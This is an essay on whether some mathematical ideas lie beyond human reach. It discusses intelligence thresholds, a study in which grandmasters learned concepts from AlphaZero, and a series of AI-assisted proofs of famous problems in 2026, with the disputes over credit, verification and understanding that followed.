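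Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because chance leaves errors that nobody can remove. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, which achieves little once the ball is nearly perfect. Chollet concedes that even smart individuals aren't quite at the bound, and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

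A bound on the ratio doesn't bound the results, though. A car engine can turn at most 100% of its fuel's energy into motion, but the car can still go further with a bigger tank.

Smith himself raises another objection. Researchers failed for decades to find simple rules for human language, yet language models now write fluently. He suspects that other phenomena obey "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but reliable enough for a machine to use. Some of what looks like chance would then be a pattern that people haven't been able to see. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some of it really is chance, and the only way to find out how much is to see whether better forecasters appear.

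Mathematics is a poor example of a task where greater intelligence eventually stops helping. Smith expected AI to become better than Tao at mathematics, but perhaps never much better than the most thoughtful humans at deciding where to get lunch. Someone choosing a restaurant lacks information about that day's cooking, whereas a mathematician who has the axioms has all the information needed to derive what follows from them.

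There can be no perfect mathematician comparable to the perfect draughts player. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical method can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for any provable statement of a given length, a computer could determine whether a statement has a proof by checking all possible proofs up to that limit. So there is no such formula, and some short theorems have only extraordinarily long proofs.

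This guarantees that hard theorems will never run out, though interesting ones might. It also doesn't guarantee that greater ability will keep helping, because no mind can prove a theorem whose shortest proof is too long.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch's argument starts from computers. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, so a better computer is only faster or has more memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way, as explainers. They can invent ideas, criticise them and build on the ones that survive, and he sees no limit to what this lets them explain. Where they lack speed or memory, they can use machines. He thinks believing in truths that another mind could understand but people never could is no better than believing in the supernatural.

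His best evidence is the growth of knowledge, since people with brains much like those of Stone Age hunters have learned quantum mechanics. A commenter in DragonGod's thread similarly suggested that any jump in the returns to intelligence comes from humans being far better at culture than other species. Yudkowsky instead emphasizes that agriculture, science and computers all arrived without anyone improving the brain, so he expects a mind that can improve itself to advance much faster. Both could be right, since people may be able to understand everything but take a long time to do it.

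But the analogy with computers does not show that people can understand everything. With enough paper and time, someone could carry out by hand every step of a program far cleverer than they are without understanding what it was doing. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that this person could also come to understand an explanation of it. One point in his favour is that people can break an explanation into small parts and then treat the parts they have mastered as single ideas, as mathematicians do when they treat a whole function as one object. This has worked well so far, but nobody has proved that it always will.

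Even if people can understand any explanation by working through it one step at a time, doing so may take too long. Someone who read one step a second would need almost 32,000 years to get through a proof of a trillion steps. If an explanation took 150 years to learn, no one would live long enough to understand all of it, even if no single part was difficult.

The ability to understand something eventually also doesn't determine who can discover it first. A simple program with no mathematical talent can list every possible string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof. Given unlimited time and memory, it will find a proof of every theorem that has one. But with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, so the program would be useless in practice.

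If Deutsch is right, humans could eventually follow any mathematical insight, though there could still be some that no human would have found in a thousand years.

### Thresholds that people can't recognise

Two participants in DragonGod's thread thought that people might be unaware of some tasks they can't do, just as a chimpanzee is unaware that it can't do algebra.

People can recognise some tasks that are beyond them. Nobody can find the prime factors of an arbitrary 100-digit number in their head, but anyone who knows what a factor is can understand the task and check an answer with a calculator. The tasks people wouldn't notice are those whose goals they can't understand.

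McGinn has developed this idea furthest. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition: a mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks that people are closed to the answers to several old philosophical problems, including how the brain produces consciousness and how free will is possible. He believes that these problems have ordinary scientific answers, but that people can't reach them because the human brain is an evolved organ with limits.

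Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. His evidence is about bewilderment, such as the feeling that grey matter couldn't possibly produce experience. But physicists calculate correctly with quantum mechanics even if none of them can picture a particle in two places at once, so bewilderment doesn't show that the true theory is out of reach. Closure arguments also tend to consider the brain alone, although people think with notation, instruments and computers. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that the human mind may still be closed to something, since they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails.

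Vlerick and Boudry's reply is less reassuring about mathematics. It requires only that people have a true result, and they would have one even if a computer had checked a proof that nobody could understand. But an insight includes seeing why a result is true. If people could only collect theorems that a machine had proved, without seeing why they were true, the machine would have insights beyond their reach.

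But McGinn's own theory gives little reason to expect this. He thinks that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness doesn't fit this pattern. Mathematical proofs fit it very well. Closure also means that success is impossible in principle, whereas a threshold requires only that the chance of success is practically nil. Mathematics could therefore have thresholds above the human range even if people aren't closed to any of it.

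### The case the thread left out

One commenter asked whether a somewhat superhuman mind would have insights completely beyond the best humans. The commenter thought a "yes" would suggest that the human range in mathematics is narrow, and a "no" that humans already cover much of what is possible. But the distance from the weakest human to the best does not determine how much room there is above the best. There are therefore four possibilities, since the human range could be narrow or wide, and in either case there could be a lot of room above it or only a little.

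| | Little room above the best human | Much room above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow human range** | Noughts and crosses among adults who know the game | The commenter's "yes" |
| **Broad human range** | The commenter's "no" | Chess |

In chess, a wide gap separates the median player from Carlsen, and engines are far ahead of him. The participant who supplied the rough chess ratings thought intelligence in general was probably similar, and preferred a diagram showing the mouse, the village idiot, Einstein and a vastly superhuman mind with no two very close together.

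A broad human range could even make "yes" more likely, because a "somewhat superhuman" lead would then be larger. Suppose again that each step in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and that the best mathematician has odds of 1 to 1,000 of finding a certain idea. If the human range is six steps wide, a mind ahead of the best mathematician by a third of that range has odds of 1 to 10. If the range is one step wide, a lead of a third gives odds of about 1 to 460.

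A "no" would also be hard to interpret, because the next threshold might be just out of that mind's reach. A chimpanzee slightly cleverer than any other still couldn't do algebra, but it would be wrong to conclude that chimpanzees can already do most of what is possible.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn superhuman ideas from a machine. AlphaZero trained without human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations inside its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players didn't already have.

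They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. The network turns each board position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the worse one at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the lists of weights that met this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They reversed the inequality when a plan was meant to avoid something. Each list represented one candidate concept.

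Many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. After training on some positions that illustrated a concept, this version had to improve on other positions that illustrated it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts weren't consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

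Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first looked for the best move themselves, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

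| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

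In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, a few moves later and come out better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players already knew that they could provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but combining the two in such a position for a long-term advantage was new.

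All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group. They may have learned only to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. Weaker versions of AlphaZero improved much less when trained on random positions from its games than when trained on positions that illustrated a concept. A similar comparison with human players would show whether they had learned the concepts.

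The study is therefore modest evidence that the best humans can learn some ideas they would struggle to find themselves. People had studied chess for centuries, yet a few solved examples seem to have been enough for the grandmasters to start using ideas they had often missed. Even before seeing the examples, the grandmasters found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves, so the ideas were not completely beyond them.

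The study also does not show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that another program could learn from examples, and they excluded any advantage that comes from computing power alone. Even after studying the solutions, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles.

Other networks may rely on ideas that are harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. These unfamiliar representations needn't be superhuman, because the network plays only at that level. People might also be able to learn them, even if they don't match any existing human concept.

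### Problems that nobody has set

In chess, the rules define winning, the player's task is clear in every position, and the result of the game shows whether a plan worked. Mathematicians also have to choose problems worth solving, and sometimes they have to invent the concepts they need. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians came across square roots of negative numbers while solving cubic equations. They had no equivalent of a won game to show them that the idea was important, and it took mathematicians more than two centuries to accept these as ordinary numbers and see how useful they were.

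AlphaZero's success is weak evidence that a machine would invent good mathematical concepts, because Lean can check a proof but not whether a definition will still be useful in fifty years. Smith expects that people will still have to tell AI what mathematics they want it to do, and why. But that concerns what people want, and a mind more capable than the best mathematicians might also be better at finding good questions.

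In one respect, new ideas should be easier to learn in mathematics than in chess. AlphaZero showed the grandmasters moves and continuations without explaining them, whereas a complete proof gives a reason for every step. Mathematicians could work through the proof, look for its main idea and try that idea on other problems. But they may have to study a new concept for years before they know whether it was worth the time.

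## The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 and what they show

Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A new proof can look superhuman because few people had tried to find one or because it is too long to read, but neither reason has much to do with a threshold. For each result, it helps to ask whether people had already found it, whether they could have found it with more time, and whether they can follow it now. Only results that people could not have found with more time would be evidence of a threshold above the human range, and nobody can directly observe whether a result is one of these.

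### A fluid that reaches unlimited speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν (nu) is the viscosity, and f is an external force. The symbols ∂, ∇ and Δ stand for rates of change in time and space. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion. The question, open for about 90 years, was whether a smooth flow can still break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time.

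On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid can break down under a smooth external force. The fluid starts at rest, the force sets it moving, and a vortex spirals inwards and speeds up without limit, though the total energy stays finite. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts such a breakdown as an answer. The proof therefore settles the prize problem as the institute worded it, but not whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

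A force f makes the problem easier to approach. A mathematician can choose a flow that blows up, substitute it into the equation, and let f be whatever balances the two sides. But the other terms grow without limit, so they have to cancel almost exactly for f to stay smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with an approximate flow and corrects the imbalance in stages.

OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They gave some groups different versions of the problem and gave others easier ones. Nearly a hundred agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without a force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI program to pass useful findings between groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and reached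 its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The general approach came from people. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of using a force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then used it, with a great deal of AI help, to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof.

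OpenAI says that it began after hearing a rumour it later traced to the pair, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It adds that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The disagreement affects who deserves the credit, but on either account people had found the approach before OpenAI's agents used it.

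### 372 problems in 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was very large, and news reports counted it in different ways. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) counts 722 research papers, while Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* counts 372 problems. Both counts can be right, since that is about two papers per problem. Round figures of 300 or 350, such as the "more than 350" findings in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), count results rather than papers. OpenAI has since corrected or withdrawn some of the papers.

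One of the results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero). These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some trivial ones, have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts of the nontrivial zeros lie between 0 and 1, but they could not rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model ruled out real parts above 11/12.

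Alex Kontorovich told the newspaper that a human with this result would get "an instant Fields Medal". He has since written his own Lean proof of the result, which *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought of the result as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

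In the same collection, Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that apply it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that in his view could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. He called the solutions deeply creative. Someone working on either problem could presumably have used the trick too, but would first have had to come across it and see that it fitted. A system that has read most of the literature has a large advantage in finding such tricks, even if its reasoning is no deeper than a good specialist's.

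OpenAI's descriptions of its results warrant some caution. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in the following days experts complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

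### Waves and search problems

On 26 October OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematics result is a claimed proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which describes how much less concentrated waves are when averaged over a short time than they can be at a single instant. In The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI says that its proof works in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room thin tubes can take up if they point in every direction. People had worked on the three-dimensional case for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) recounts. People had therefore been making progress recently, but we can't tell from the three-dimensional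 proof how long they would have taken to prove the conjecture in other dimensions.

The computer science result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts believed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A method that took 2^(n/100) steps would therefore be a huge improvement but would not refute it. OpenAI's model found a method that, for every c above zero, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

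OpenAI dates the discovery to 16 October and the Lean check to the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT, but wrote that their involvement should not count as certification. They also asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which it agreed to publish.

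Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its own disproof. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October as well, with no human input. If so, more than one leading system could solve the problem, and the solution didn't depend on a single lucky run. But the companies themselves supplied both dates, and rivals who watch each other closely may also choose the same problems.

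The fact that people didn't find this algorithm is weaker evidence about human ability than it seems, because few people spend years trying to refute something they believe, and hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. Researchers did look for faster ways to solve 3-SAT, but most didn't expect to find a subexponential algorithm.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem, or less

The result in physics concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Another Clay prize requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part.

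OpenAI asked five outside physicists, led by David Gross, to examine the work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof.

The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit disputes that OpenAI has solved even half of the prize problem. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he calls the result weak existence. The method takes a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them converge to a limit, but others may converge to a different limit. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has one subsequence that converges to 0 and another that converges to 1. The official description of the prize problem, by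 Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes this kind of existence unless other techniques establish further properties of the limit. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proves neither a unique limit nor a mass gap.

Woit seems right about the wording, though Jaffe himself sits on Gross's committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". After criticism of their secrecy, the physicists released the long manuscript later in November. Woit responded in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few new ideas in it. He had plainly not studied all 1,147 pages, and he was angry about the publicity, so his verdict is a first impression.

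### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

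A Lean proof can be misleading if it proves an easier statement than the one advertised or assumes something it should have proved, and the checks covered both problems. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement is identical to the one already in Mathlib, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, an important family of related functions, but not for all such families.

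Sutherland also ran checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean. One accepted the proof in about three minutes and another in about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those rules add little to what the checkers have already established about whether the theorem is true.

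The human share is harder to determine. According to Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had spent years preparing for the problem, and he guided Claude towards an approach that resembled a simpler mathematical setting. HeadTopics dates the start of serious work to 6 October, the day of OpenAI's partial result. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods, and they reached the generalised version the next day. One of Claude's suggestions, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), was how many theta lifts to chain together. Theta lifts carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another.

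In his note, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he acknowledged a limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. This is strong evidence that Claude contributed things he couldn't have supplied in the time, but other mathematicians specialise in the areas he found difficult, so it is weak evidence about what people in general could have supplied. His account is also the only one so far, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mint reports that he asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to list its shares. Outsiders can use the Lean files to check the theorem, but not to find out who contributed which ideas.

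### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

OpenAI also published a conventional paper with its Navier–Stokes proof, but the Lean check does not cover that paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When told to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

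Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper controls m derivatives of a solution with m + 4 derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean result needs m + 5. At another point the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument. The first mismatch does not necessarily affect the theorem, because smooth functions have derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same refereeing as any other paper.

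They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it doesn't tell us how often AI mistranslates ordinary ones. But mismatches do occur elsewhere. A note in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* indicates that, for one of the October results, the Lean proof OpenAI lists establishes a different statement from the one in the title.

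Any superhuman ideas would be hard to find here, because the Lean proof, though certainly valid, is nearly unreadable, and the readable paper might not contain the ideas that made the Lean proof work.

### Whether people would have got there

The table applies the three questions to the main results. The entries in the middle column are judgments, and some could easily be wrong.

| Result | Had people already proved it? | Could they have done so with more time? | Can they follow the proof? |
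|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a force | No | Probably, since people had opened the route | Perhaps, but the paper and the Lean proof differ |
| Riemann zeros excluded above 11/12 | No | Unknown | Apparently, since a mathematician has written another proof |
| Kakeya in every dimension | Only up to three dimensions | Probably, after the advance of 2025 | Unknown |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | No | Unknown, since few people tried | Experts are examining it |
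| Yang–Mills existence, in the weak sense | No | Probably, at least for much of it | Not fully by November |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Unknown | Not yet as a whole |

Witten has given the most direct testimony about whether people could have produced OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, though it was very complicated, and he told The Economist that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof required more people with a rare ability, not an ability that no human has. Ten ordinary physicists would not have been enough, so there is still a threshold, but it lies within the range of human ability.

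Witten's remark may not apply to the whole proof. When he and Jaffe described the prize problem, they thought known methods could probably construct the theory in a finite space that wraps round on itself. But they added, in a passage quoted in Woit's post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that present methods did not suggest how to get from there to infinite space. OpenAI claims to have made that step, though only in the weak sense to which Woit objects. Ten mathematicians like Balaban might therefore have completed most of the proof and still needed a new idea for the last step.

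In 88 hours, the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof produced about 130 billion tokens, or very roughly 100 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 2,000 years to get through them. The short running time is therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem was. The result may owe more to how many things the agents could try and share than to the quality of any one idea.

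The Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a result that people could not have proved, since many of the best mathematicians tried and failed over 167 years. But Fermat's Last Theorem stayed open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it, using methods that did not exist for most of that time. Much of the mathematics in Alpöge's proof is also recent, so people have had the necessary tools for far less than 167 years. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*.

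This argument can prove too much, because every proof consists of familiar steps if one looks closely enough, and Lean depends on that. The difficulty of finding the right combination is what matters. There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six techniques from a list of a thousand, so mathematicians use judgment to discard nearly all of them without trying them. If Claude's judgment led it to a combination that people would always have discarded, then it had an insight beyond them, even though it used only human tools.

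Even the people closest to a problem may be unable to tell whether they could have solved it without AI. In February the physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues published a result about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together. They had been stuck until OpenAI's models suggested the answer and proved it. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger said that they might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have found one. The evidence that people needed AI is slightly better for Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it and failed, but one person's failure is only weak evidence that nobody could have succeeded.

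AI is also destroying the evidence that would help answer the question. Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned after the Navier–Stokes announcement that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a massive AI effort to finish the problem first. Nobody will learn how far mathematicians would have taken Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach without AI. A company could preserve some of this evidence by withholding a new proof for a few years while the people already working on the problem carried on without it, though mathematicians might well refuse such a strange request.

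Even a clear answer would not settle the original question, which was about a human-like mind. Ten thousand agents that share messages might solve a problem above the best human's threshold because there are so many of them, even if none of them has an idea that a person couldn't have.

### Why length is not depth

Alpöge's proof may not be as far beyond people as its length suggests, because length doesn't measure how hard the ideas are to find. CNA puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 120 years to read at one page an hour and 40 hours a week. But multiplying two 10,000-digit numbers by hand would take 100 million single-digit multiplications, using only ideas a schoolchild knows. Georg Cantor's argument that there are more real numbers than whole numbers fits into a paragraph, though nobody thought of it until the nineteenth century.

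Lines of Lean are an even worse measure than pages. The 18-page Erdős proof took 1.2 million lines, while the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof took about a million. Alpöge's 17 million lines would correspond to about 260 pages at the first rate and about 20,000 at the second. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that someone may yet find a much shorter proof.

Length can also explain why experts don't yet understand these proofs. A full-time reader would need about 29 weeks to read the Yang–Mills manuscript at a page an hour, and the committee gave its verdict only nine weeks after OpenAI's model had written it. We would expect the committee not to understand it fully even if every page were routine. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times he didn't know whether anyone understood OpenAI's October proof of a special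 case of the Hodge conjecture. He said this within about two months of the proof's release, when we would likewise not expect full understanding even of a routine proof. If specialists still could not follow a clear explanation after years of study, that would be much better evidence that an idea was beyond human understanding.

### Proof digestion

Tao uses the term proof digestion for the work of simplifying, explaining and reusing a proof already known to be correct. Mathematicians have always done some of this, but the proof used to come from an author who understood it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, a theorem that nobody understands is unfinished work. In the CNA commentary, a professor similarly argues that his colleagues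 have attached too much prestige to proofs and too little to understanding them.

Digesting these proofs is also the best available test of whether people can follow superhuman mathematics, and it has gone fairly well so far. Strominger's group needed a week to take apart the AI's solution, check it by hand and write it up. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a draft explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof within two days of its release, according to unwire.hk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees clever new ideas in OpenAI's October papers, and writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he has no doubt mathematicians could do new things with those ideas once they understood them. But these are early cases, and people probably digest the easiest proofs first.

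AI may also take over much of this work. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents, as Woit noted in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. If people can learn the ideas from such documents, the proofs are within human understanding, even if no human could have written the explanation.

AI companies may have little reason to pay for the work of understanding proofs. In September, 25 Fields medallists wrote in an open letter that the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians diverge deeply, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026). A company can show off its model with a certified theorem whether or not anyone understands the proof. Other people can also build on the theorem without understanding its proof. Harald Schilly's Lean proof of a theorem about distances between points uses lemmas from one of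 OpenAI's Lean proofs, and he needed only their statements to use them.
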